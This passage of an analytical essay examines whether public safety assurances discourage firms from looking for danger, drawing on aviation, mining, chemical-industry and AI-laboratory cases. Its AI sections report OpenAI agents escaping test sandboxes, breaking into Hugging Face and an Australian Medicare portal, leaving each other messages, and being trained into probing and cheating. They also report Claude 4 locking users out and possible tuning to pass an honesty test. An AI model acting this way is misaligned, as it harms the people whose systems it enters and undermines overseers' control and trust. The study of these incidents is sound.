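Boeing's employees had a promise to protect, whereas the Nimrod's engineers had mainly inherited confidence in the aircraft. The Nimrod is therefore better evidence that confidence in a product weakens the search for danger than that public assurances weaken it. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which had distracted people from keeping aircraft safe. A shortage of time could explain why some hazard assessments were unfinished, but it hardly explains a leak rating that the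 fleet's own records contradicted.

### Do safety cases encourage people to find what they expect?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the problem goes beyond careless authors, because asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. She proposes that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe. Looking for ways to start a fire would lead a team to examine the hot pipe rather than cite the aircraft's 30 years of flying as evidence that it is safe. She also notes that there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

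Defenders of safety cases reply that people can be biased whatever documents they write, and that a written argument at least sets out its assumptions so that a sceptical reader can attack them. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed a method called Assurance 2.0, which requires authors to look for "defeaters", reasons each claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with them. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but to shorten them and rename them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong.

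Defenders of safety cases can point to the MAX, which Boeing certified mainly through separate hazard assessments, without one overall safety case. The assumption about pilots' reactions still survived. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA review found that an independent reader could not have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment. A single argument might have made it obvious that the design depended on pilots reacting within four seconds to a system they had never heard of. But if Boeing's employees had written that argument under the same pressure to avoid simulator training, they might also have described MCAS as a small addition.

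Who challenges the argument therefore probably matters more than its format. To help settle how much the instructions matter, researchers could plant known faults in a design, ask some engineering teams to argue that it is safe and others to argue that it is dangerous, and count how many faults each group finds. If Leveson is right, the teams arguing for danger should find more. A third group, which argues for safety but must also list defeaters, would show whether her critics' remedy works.

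## When public promises make firms safer

Fear of public embarrassment discourages a firm from looking for hazards, but it could also push managers to fix them before anyone else finds out. The best evidence comes from American mines, whose owners had to show investors their safety records, and from a chemical industry programme whose members promised to behave better.

### Mines that had to publish their safety records

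An explosion killed 29 miners at West Virginia's Upper Big Branch coal mine in April 2010. Inspectors had cited the mine more than 600 times in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. A senator from the state then added a provision to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks, requiring mining companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records must include deaths, flagrant violations and pending legal actions, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Companies must also notify the SEC whenever they receive an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach.

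Anyone could already look up these records on the mine safety regulator's website, so the rule mainly changed who noticed them. This let researchers study the effect of the extra attention. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines whose owners had to file with the SEC to mines whose owners did not. According to Chicago Booth's summary, *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the rule reduced safety citations by about 11 percent, injuries by 13 percent and productivity by 0.9 percent.

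Mine operators report their own injuries, so they could have started hiding them. But citations, which government inspectors write, fell by a similar amount, and the loss of productivity suggests that miners were spending more time on safety. A more serious objection is that the company that ran Upper Big Branch was itself publicly listed. The disaster may have frightened other listed companies more than private ones, so some of the improvement might have happened without the rule.

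The researchers think investors caused the change. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company reported a danger order to the SEC as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. The median share price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. However, *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, a study of coal companies, found no market reaction to their mandatory safety disclosures. Managers may instead have disliked seeing the figures in a report that their chief executive had to sign.

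Publishing a record is different from giving an assurance. An owner who reports 40 citations has not claimed that the mine is safe, so the owner would have little or nothing to retract after a forty-first. The owner also can't improve the figures by checking less, because inspectors do much of the checking. The heater company, however, chose its own tests, so a duty to publish every result could have led it to run fewer. The mine study is therefore good evidence that exposure makes firms safer, but it did not test whether a firm that calls its product safe then looks harder for danger.

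Congress also decided what the mines had to report. AI companies have more discretion, because US securities law requires them to disclose only risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to company filings from before and after each one. In half the cases, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, but only 2 percent of harms to things like democratic processes and the supply of reliable information.

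### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry was already falling, and it dropped from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In the late 1980s the main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme mandatory for its members. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe codes containing more than 100 management practices. Each firm set its own targets under the codes, and its chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

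Outsiders can check promises about conduct. Researchers now do this when they score AI firms on their voluntary commitments, but members of Responsible Care made it difficult. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how campaigners called 192 member plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. When the campaigners tried again in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

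King and Lenox tracked toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and comparing each plant with others of similar size and type. Dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. That gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between firms. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members were improving too, but the programme did not appear to speed up their improvement.

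Comparing members with non-members is difficult because firms chose whether to join. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to pollution at the plant being studied. In an example from an earlier version of their study, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure doesn't clean up Dow's plant in Louisiana. Using such differences, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 percent a year, so the increase offset about four years of reductions.

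The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give the underlying figures.

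| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, recorded | 1.12 |
| Members, recorded | 1.59 |
| Members, as the model estimates them | 1.32 |
| The same plants, if their owners had not joined | 4.31 |

Members had more accidents than non-members. The programme looks successful only if members would otherwise have had almost four times the non-members' rate. That is possible, since firms with dangerous plants had more reason to join, but that is a large difference to infer from a model. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Li and her colleagues applied a similar method to 1995 to 2010 and found no significant benefit. The programme may have helped only at first, or other firms may have caught up.

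### Why accidents and pollution might differ

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that firms kept their promise to prevent accidents because it was in their own interest. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents by focusing more on safety. The programme encouraged this by making chief executives sign reports and face their peers at regular meetings. Reducing pollution usually requires a firm to buy equipment or redesign its process, and the firm often gains little because the law does not restrict several of the chemicals and the neighbours suffer most of the harm.

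Joining the programme could also protect a dirty firm from criticism. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell good firms from bad when all of them follow the same code. After an accident, a member could cite its membership as evidence that it had not been negligent. People can thus take a promise about conduct as a general assurance that the firm is safe, which can reduce the pressure on the firm to keep the promise.

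King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation programmes probably need penalties from well-informed outsiders. They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects reactors. The institute had twice given the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

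From 2005, the chemical industry's association required every member to obtain independent certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. The certifiers examined management practices, so a plant could pass without polluting less. These results are evidence against certifying management practices, but we can infer little from them about penalties tied to a plant's actual pollution or accidents, which nobody has tried in this programme.

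### Holding a firm to its aspirations

Even without formal penalties, staff and critics may be able to hold a firm to its public statements. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that aspirational talk, meaning claims about social responsibility that a company's conduct does not yet match, can stimulate improvement. In *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), they accept that companies often choose vague words so that they can later dispute what they meant. This vagueness can backfire, as when BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" inspired parodies and increased the pressure on the company to give up fossil fuels.

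An honest aspiration has an advantage over a claim about the product because engineers can find faults without contradicting it. If the heater company announces that it is working towards a heater that cannot start a fire, it admits that its current heater can, so finding a loose connector is consistent with the announcement. The company loses this advantage if it words its aspiration as a fact, and Christensen and colleagues note that companies often obscure this difference to motivate people.

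Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, looked for this process among banks that had signed the Equator Principles. These are voluntary social and environmental rules for financing large projects such as dams and mines. Ten banks launched the principles in 2003 after campaigns by environmental groups. The researchers interviewed 34 people and analysed more than 750 documents. At first the banks mostly celebrated how many of them had signed, while campaigners complained that little had changed. From about 2007, the banks wrote more about putting the principles into practice, in language much like their critics'. Staff hired to apply the rules also pushed for change from inside the banks, sometimes with the campaigners' help.

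The researchers say they cannot tell whether the criticism caused this shift, and they measured what banks wrote more than what they financed. Some interviewees also said that banks evaded the rules by relabelling project loans as ordinary corporate lending, which the principles did not cover, or by inventing intermediate risk grades to keep projects out of the strictest category. The promise therefore gave some employees a reason to misclassify risks, even though it helped others press for higher standards.

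*Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article, argues that employees notice when managers keep repeating an aspiration without changing anything, and eventually disengage. For example, an engineer who has heard "safety comes first" at every meeting but has seen her safety proposals refused may stop making them.

Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for people's tendency to feel freer to behave badly after doing something good. *License to Ill* (2013), by Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong, applied the idea to companies. Among 49 large American firms, those with a better record of social responsibility later behaved more irresponsibly, especially if their chief executives made a public show of being moral. By the same logic, managers whose firm had just been praised for publishing its safety tests might feel entitled to skip the next one. But the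 sample was small, and the study measured firms' actions rather than their promises.

### What disasters leave out

Most of the evidence that assurances weaken safety comes from disasters. Disaster records show in detail why particular people made particular decisions, but they are a poor guide to how often people make such decisions. The studies of mines and chemical plants have the opposite problem.

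Investigators study companies whose products failed. Suppose 95 percent of firms in dangerous industries tell the public their products are safe, and this has no effect on accidents. About 19 of every 20 firms that suffer a disaster will still have given that assurance. A company that found a fault because it had promised to look for one would probably have avoided disaster, so no parliament would have demanded to see its emails. The comparison between Fukushima and Tokai Daini is valuable because it includes a plant that took precautions under much the same public claims.

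Serious accidents are too rare to show how careful a single firm is, so waiting for more of them would not help much. The chemical plants in the accident study had 304 serious accidents in 23,780 plant-years, or about one every 78 years at an average plant.

Investigators also know the outcome when they judge a warning. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told judged that outcome more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. An inquiry that reads an engineer's warning after the crash may likewise find it more compelling than it was when it arrived among dozens of others. Investigators could correct for this by collecting every warning from the same year that seemed about as serious and checking how the firm treated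 those that came to nothing. If managers rejected most of them, their rejection of the one that mattered is weaker evidence of the assurance's effect.

Finally, several causes usually act together. Merck's slide listed three reasons against a heart trial, and TEPCO named cost, workload and weak skills alongside its fear of admitting danger. An inquiry can establish that a reason was present, but it cannot test whether the decision would have changed without it.

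### An experiment with safety labels

An experiment could remove one cause at a time. An insurer that covers several hundred small makers of electrical goods would be well placed to run it. An independent laboratory would first check that each product was safe enough to justify the claim used in the experiment. The insurer would then randomly assign the makers to three equal groups. The first would print a claim about the product, such as "Safe to leave on overnight". The second would promise to run a stated test on every model and publish the results, and the third would print nothing about safety.

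After a year of sales, the insurer would offer every maker a free test for a different fault. It would also send each maker the same 20 photographs of returned goods and ask staff to grade the damage. Because the test is free and the photographs are identical, neither cost nor better products could explain a difference between the groups. With 135 makers in each group, if acceptance of the test fell from 80 to 65 percent, the insurer would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

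If makers that had printed the claim refused the test more often than makers that had not, the assurance itself would be discouraging the search for faults. If they accepted it more often, that would be the first direct evidence that assurances encourage the search. The photographs would help to distinguish staff who had come to believe the label from those who merely feared a retraction. Believers should rate the damage as less serious even when they answered anonymously, while staff who feared a retraction should do so only when the company could see their answers.

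Small manufacturers have less to lose than Boeing, so the effect might be larger in big firms. To test this, researchers would need a big firm's dated test plans and hazard ratings for several products, from before and after it made a public claim about only some of them. Public data can't replace these records. For example, the matched incidents and filings that Allmendinger and colleagues released could show whether AI companies describe a risk differently after reassuring the public about it, but not whether they test for it less.

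## What AI laboratories tell the public and what they find internally

AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, give most of their safety assurances in two kinds of document. A frontier safety framework sets out which tests and safeguards a laboratory's rules link to dangerous capabilities. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests, safeguards and known risks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. Nine of these contained capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company should introduce stronger safeguards.

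Outsiders can compare these documents with what a laboratory later does. They know much less about how the laboratory made its decisions, because no inquiry has yet obtained a laboratory's internal safety records on the scale that Congress obtained Boeing's.

### Four kinds of assurance

The most precise assurance is that a model falls below a capability threshold. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that writes software, OpenAI stated that the model "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity". High is the lower of two levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a model that reaches it may go on sale only with extra safeguards. The upper level, Critical, requires safeguards even during development. A test showing that the model could automate attacks on well-defended computers would contradict the assurance. At High, this would cause some delay and annoy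 some customers, but at Critical it could halt work on the next product.

A laboratory may also say that the overall risk is low once its safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works on many different requests, but adds, "We believe this risk to be sufficiently minimized". Evidence that people could easily find such jailbreaks and use them unnoticed would contradict this, and the company might have to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale. But OpenAI puts no number on "sufficiently", so it could find considerable evidence of risk before it had to revise the claim.

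Laboratories also assure the public that they follow their own frameworks, which are promises about conduct. If a laboratory says it followed its framework but forgot to run a test, running the test later does not make the statement true. If staff discovered in an internal review that a required safeguard had been skipped, that finding would contradict the statement. The laboratory could then face fines under state law, awkward questions from customers and pressure to withdraw the model.

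Assurances that a product is safe for its users are usually more modest. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reports "statistically significant improvements" on tests of how the model responds to self-harm, and describes simulated conversations that test for emotional reliance. A study of real people could contradict this reassurance if it found that long conversations made some users more isolated. OpenAI might then have to change features that people enjoy, and could face lawsuits like those against Meta.

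### Tests that are missing

No public document shows an AI laboratory refusing to run a safety test because the result might contradict an assurance. The lack of such a document is weak evidence that laboratories behave better than Merck, because Merck's internal papers became public only after lawsuits and a congressional inquiry. Public cases of missing tests do not show why the tests are missing.

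On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors laboratories' commitments, asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run further evaluations and found Deep Think "safe to launch".

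Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If Google's second answer is accurate, however, the company ran new tests but did not publish them before the launch.

Laboratories also promise to do very little to look for dangers they have not already named. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. TEPCO's published risk figures had a similar weakness,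 since they left out tsunamis.

These scores measure what companies have committed to in writing. A laboratory could search hard for unknown dangers without promising to, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The gaps in these commitments are therefore poor evidence that laboratories are avoiding bad news, although they leave laboratories free to do so.

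### Research that stays inside the laboratory

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look less capable or less safe than rival models. Google DeepMind replied that its new rules preserved its researchers' ability to publish. The same month, it released a paper of more than 100 pages on its approach to the safety of advanced AI. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that much of the safety work there went unpublished.

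Most unpublished results probably stay unpublished for ordinary reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks, and many results are too minor to justify one. Some results, such as a working jailbreak, would help attackers. The reported worry about making Gemini look unsafe is more relevant, but it concerns whether to publish finished work, and a company can withhold an unwelcome result and still act on it.

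Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether laboratories keep their promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

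One study scored AI companies on the public evidence that they had kept eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, with an average of 53 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero meant the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score the same as one with none. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, promised publication. The study is better evidence that outsiders cannot check these assurances than that companies have broken them. It also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

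Employees may know of findings that the public has not seen. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported on staff fears about unreleased models. Such fears could come from an alarming test result, which would be a contrary finding if it conflicted with the laboratory's earlier public statements. They could also come from general unease about how quickly the models are improving, which the laboratories' leaders also often express.

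### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the tests the company used as warning signs.

The Midas Project argued that the rating also required OpenAI, under its framework, to have safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. It saw no sign of these safeguards and accused OpenAI of ignoring the requirement. A new California law requires large laboratories to follow their own frameworks, so the group was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company said it was "confident in our compliance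 with frontier safety laws". The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

In its defence, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The model had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed that the model lacked it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

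The defence relied on a measurement that OpenAI could not make properly. OpenAI admits in its system card that it had no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy. It also reports that US government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. The testers' experts were using the model, so this does not show that it could work alone for that long, but it was a reason to want a better test.

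Like the heater company with its 200-hour run, OpenAI based a reassuring conclusion on a test that might have missed the problem. Unlike the heater company, whose safety file did not mention the test's weakness, OpenAI published it and said it was working on better measurements. Measuring what a model can do over several days is also difficult. The timing is the stronger sign of pressure, because OpenAI explained its narrower reading of the rule in the system card for the first model to which the broader reading would have applied. By then, accepting the broader reading would have meant delaying the launch or admitting a breach.

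xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also found that one of its rules did not apply. In August 2025 it published a framework that, as Gallagher describes it, barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company said the limit did not cover a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. That could reflect more honest behaviour, or it could mean that xAI had worked on the test until the model passed.

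In both disputes, the company published the result that caused the trouble, but the pressure seems to have affected what the company was obliged to do about it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if a model was about to reach a threshold and the required safeguards were not ready. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old rule had begun to worry him because the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Anthropic would then have had to protect its models against theft by state-backed hackers, and he saw no plausible way to do that in time without something close to a pause, possibly lasting years.

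An Anthropic employee who took part in the work said that a public commitment by the company left him feeling an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. His account is the closest thing to direct evidence that a public commitment put pressure on a laboratory's view of risk, and it embarrassed his employer. But he was also arguing for a change that the pressure helped to justify, and he describes how the company judged its models without mentioning any test that it avoided.

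Such pressure is harder to resist when the evidence is uncertain. More than nine months after Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards, and after work that included a large randomised trial, it still could not make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low, and it had not found compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone". Honest experts can disagree about the same results there, so if one answer would set the company back by a year's work, the prospect of that setback can influence the decision without anyone lying.

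Under its new policy, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. Karnofsky expects it to be easier to write honestly about risk when an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggers such drastic consequences. In the earlier calculation, this lowers R, what a firm loses by retracting an assurance, and so makes a study more worthwhile.

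The revision also means that a bad result obliges Anthropic to do less. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company called the risk unacceptable but defended releasing the model would not send the same signal. They still came to view the revision more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The company kept its existing safeguards, but in most cases it still decides whether its own reports are good enough, because the policy requires outside review only under narrow conditions.

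Others were angrier. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated the revision as a question of trust and pointed out that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Gallagher complained that Anthropic had already written a separate, much less detailed framework to satisfy California's law, which left its fuller promises without legal force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) answers part of the criticism by stating that the company always meant the policy to be "a living document". Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were more binding than they were.

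Anthropic lost this trust by withdrawing a promise, even though no test result had contradicted any of its claims. Karnofsky preferred to revise the policy early because he thought a change at the last possible moment would send a much worse signal to other laboratories. A company is also easier to believe if it changes its rules before it knows the test results rather than afterwards. Stelling and colleagues found that some laboratories had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why, so outsiders cannot tell whether those changes were sensible corrections or retreats.

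### Incidents that came to light late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

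| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models get in | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | By 24 September |

A company that takes a long time to disclose an incident may not have known about it, which poor monitoring is enough to explain. It may also have known and kept quiet, and fear of contradicting a public assurance most directly explains that silence.

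In the Hugging Face case, most of OpenAI's delay was in noticing the intrusion. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, that investigators made the connection on 20 July, and that OpenAI told the public the next day. That disclosure was fast, but Hugging Face was already looking for the culprit, so OpenAI could not have counted on staying hidden.

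The more serious delay began earlier, in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission and leave messages for each other on a message board. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after part of its research infrastructure failed. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They fixed some of the security problems, and testing resumed. NASA also failed to pass warnings between its many offices. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone withheld the information to protect a public statement, but OpenAI is the only source for these events.

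The Medicare case is harder to judge because the public record does not establish when OpenAI first understood what had happened. OpenAI told the Australian agency 84 days after the intrusion. If it knew in July, it needs to explain why it did not tell the agency sooner. If it found out in September while reviewing old records, the main problem was its monitoring. The government caused some of the delay after 10 September, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found emails and texts showing delays in Canberra.

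The two victims reacted very differently. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that he also raised the delay with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described the hack in a speech to the United Nations. A company and a government have different reasons to be angry, so the comparison proves little. But if this pattern holds for other victims, laboratories will have a reason to look for incidents and report them quickly.

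OpenAI began to publish incidents more systematically that autumn. On 16 September it released six reports. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first under a new disclosure framework. OpenAI also introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated "critical" but had taken months to discover and disclose (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many others there were, but publishing these still gives the company something to lose if a journalist or a victim finds one it should have included.

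The incidents also show which hazards OpenAI had prioritized. In its February system card, the company wrote that its cybersecurity work had so far focused on misuse by outsiders. It monitored its own staff's use of the models only after the fact, and it admitted that this could not prevent harm. During the July test, it deliberately left some safeguards off to see what the models could do.

Anthropic's models broke into three companies during tests while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that both laboratories acknowledged safeguards were off. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told her and other reporters that published evaluations may not represent how laboratories use their models.

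The evidence does not establish that the laboratories neglected internal dangers because their assurances were about released products, although the dates are consistent with this. OpenAI gave another reason in February, saying it considered misuse the most immediate risk. It had also announced that it was speeding up work on internal safeguards five months before they failed.

### Why laboratories advertise danger

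Unlike TEPCO, AI laboratories tell the public that their own products might be dangerous. Leaders of several laboratories have warned for years that AI could endanger humanity. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Altman announced on social media that it was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

Laboratories also publish embarrassing results. In its August account of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reported that its training had encouraged some of its models' cheating. During one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thought this might have made the model mainly responsible for the intrusion more likely to use similar methods in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic got some very unfriendly headlines after its 2025 system card for Claude 4 reported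 that, in extreme test scenarios, the model sometimes locked users out of computer systems or emailed the police and the press about the users' wrongdoing.

These disclosures are evidence that firms which give safety assurances do not always hide bad news, but some disclosures hurt the firm less than others. A High rating in cybersecurity is both a warning to the public and a sign to customers that the model is exceptionally good with computers. A warning that a heater can start fires does not make the heater more attractive to buyers. Warnings about future AI hurt a laboratory even less, because they do not contradict anything it has said about the product it sells today. OpenAI's admission about its training also hurt it less than it might have, because the public already knew about the intrusion.

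In its February system card, OpenAI judged the risk from unknown jailbreaks acceptable, mainly because it expected them to be hard to find. The same document included test results that weakened this reason. OpenAI's hired testers found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, or one for every 229 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute then developed one in about ten hours. The results did not refute OpenAI's conclusion, because the institute's method needed repeated attempts and OpenAI also relied on monitoring accounts to catch misuse. Unlike Merck, which left the VIGOR trial off the card it gave its sales staff, OpenAI disclosed the unfavourable evidence, although it released the model before fixing the jailbreaks.

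After the Hugging Face intrusion, outsiders asked OpenAI whether its models had reached the Critical risk level. In its framework, OpenAI says it will halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the models had reached it. OpenAI did not answer the question directly. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a thorough review.

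OpenAI had a reasonable case for waiting to decide whether the Critical rating applied. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and even the head of the Midas Project, which had criticised OpenAI in February, accepted that this wording left room for dispute. Before settling the rating, OpenAI also locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and tightened its safeguards. Still, in February the company had rated a model High because it could not rule out that the rating was warranted. In July it did not publicly apply the same precaution to the Critical rating, which would have had much greater consequences.

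Together with Karnofsky's account, this suggests that advertising danger only limits the pressure to certain claims. A laboratory can easily say that its model is powerful, or that AI in general is dangerous. It has more to lose by saying that its safeguards failed, that it broke its own rules, that a product harmed its users, or that a model crossed a threshold that requires it to stop. This evidence comes from only two cases, and OpenAI's silence in July may have been ordinary caution during an investigation.

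Researchers could test the idea by collecting every system card in which a model came close to a threshold, and recording how strong the evidence was and what the next rating would have required. If the pressure is confined in this way, laboratories should accept a higher rating on weak evidence when they already have the safeguards it calls for, and demand much stronger evidence when the higher rating would mean a pause. The cards would not reveal tests that nobody ran, so researchers would also need the laboratories' dated test plans, including the proposals that managers turned down.

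## Laws on what AI laboratories say about safety

Since January 2026, California has banned AI laboratories from making certain false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed one whose duties begin in stages. Whether such a ban encourages a laboratory to look for danger depends largely on what the state must prove about the laboratory. If the state must prove that the laboratory knew its statement was false, a laboratory that never checked is unlikely to be found in violation.

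### What the speaker has to know

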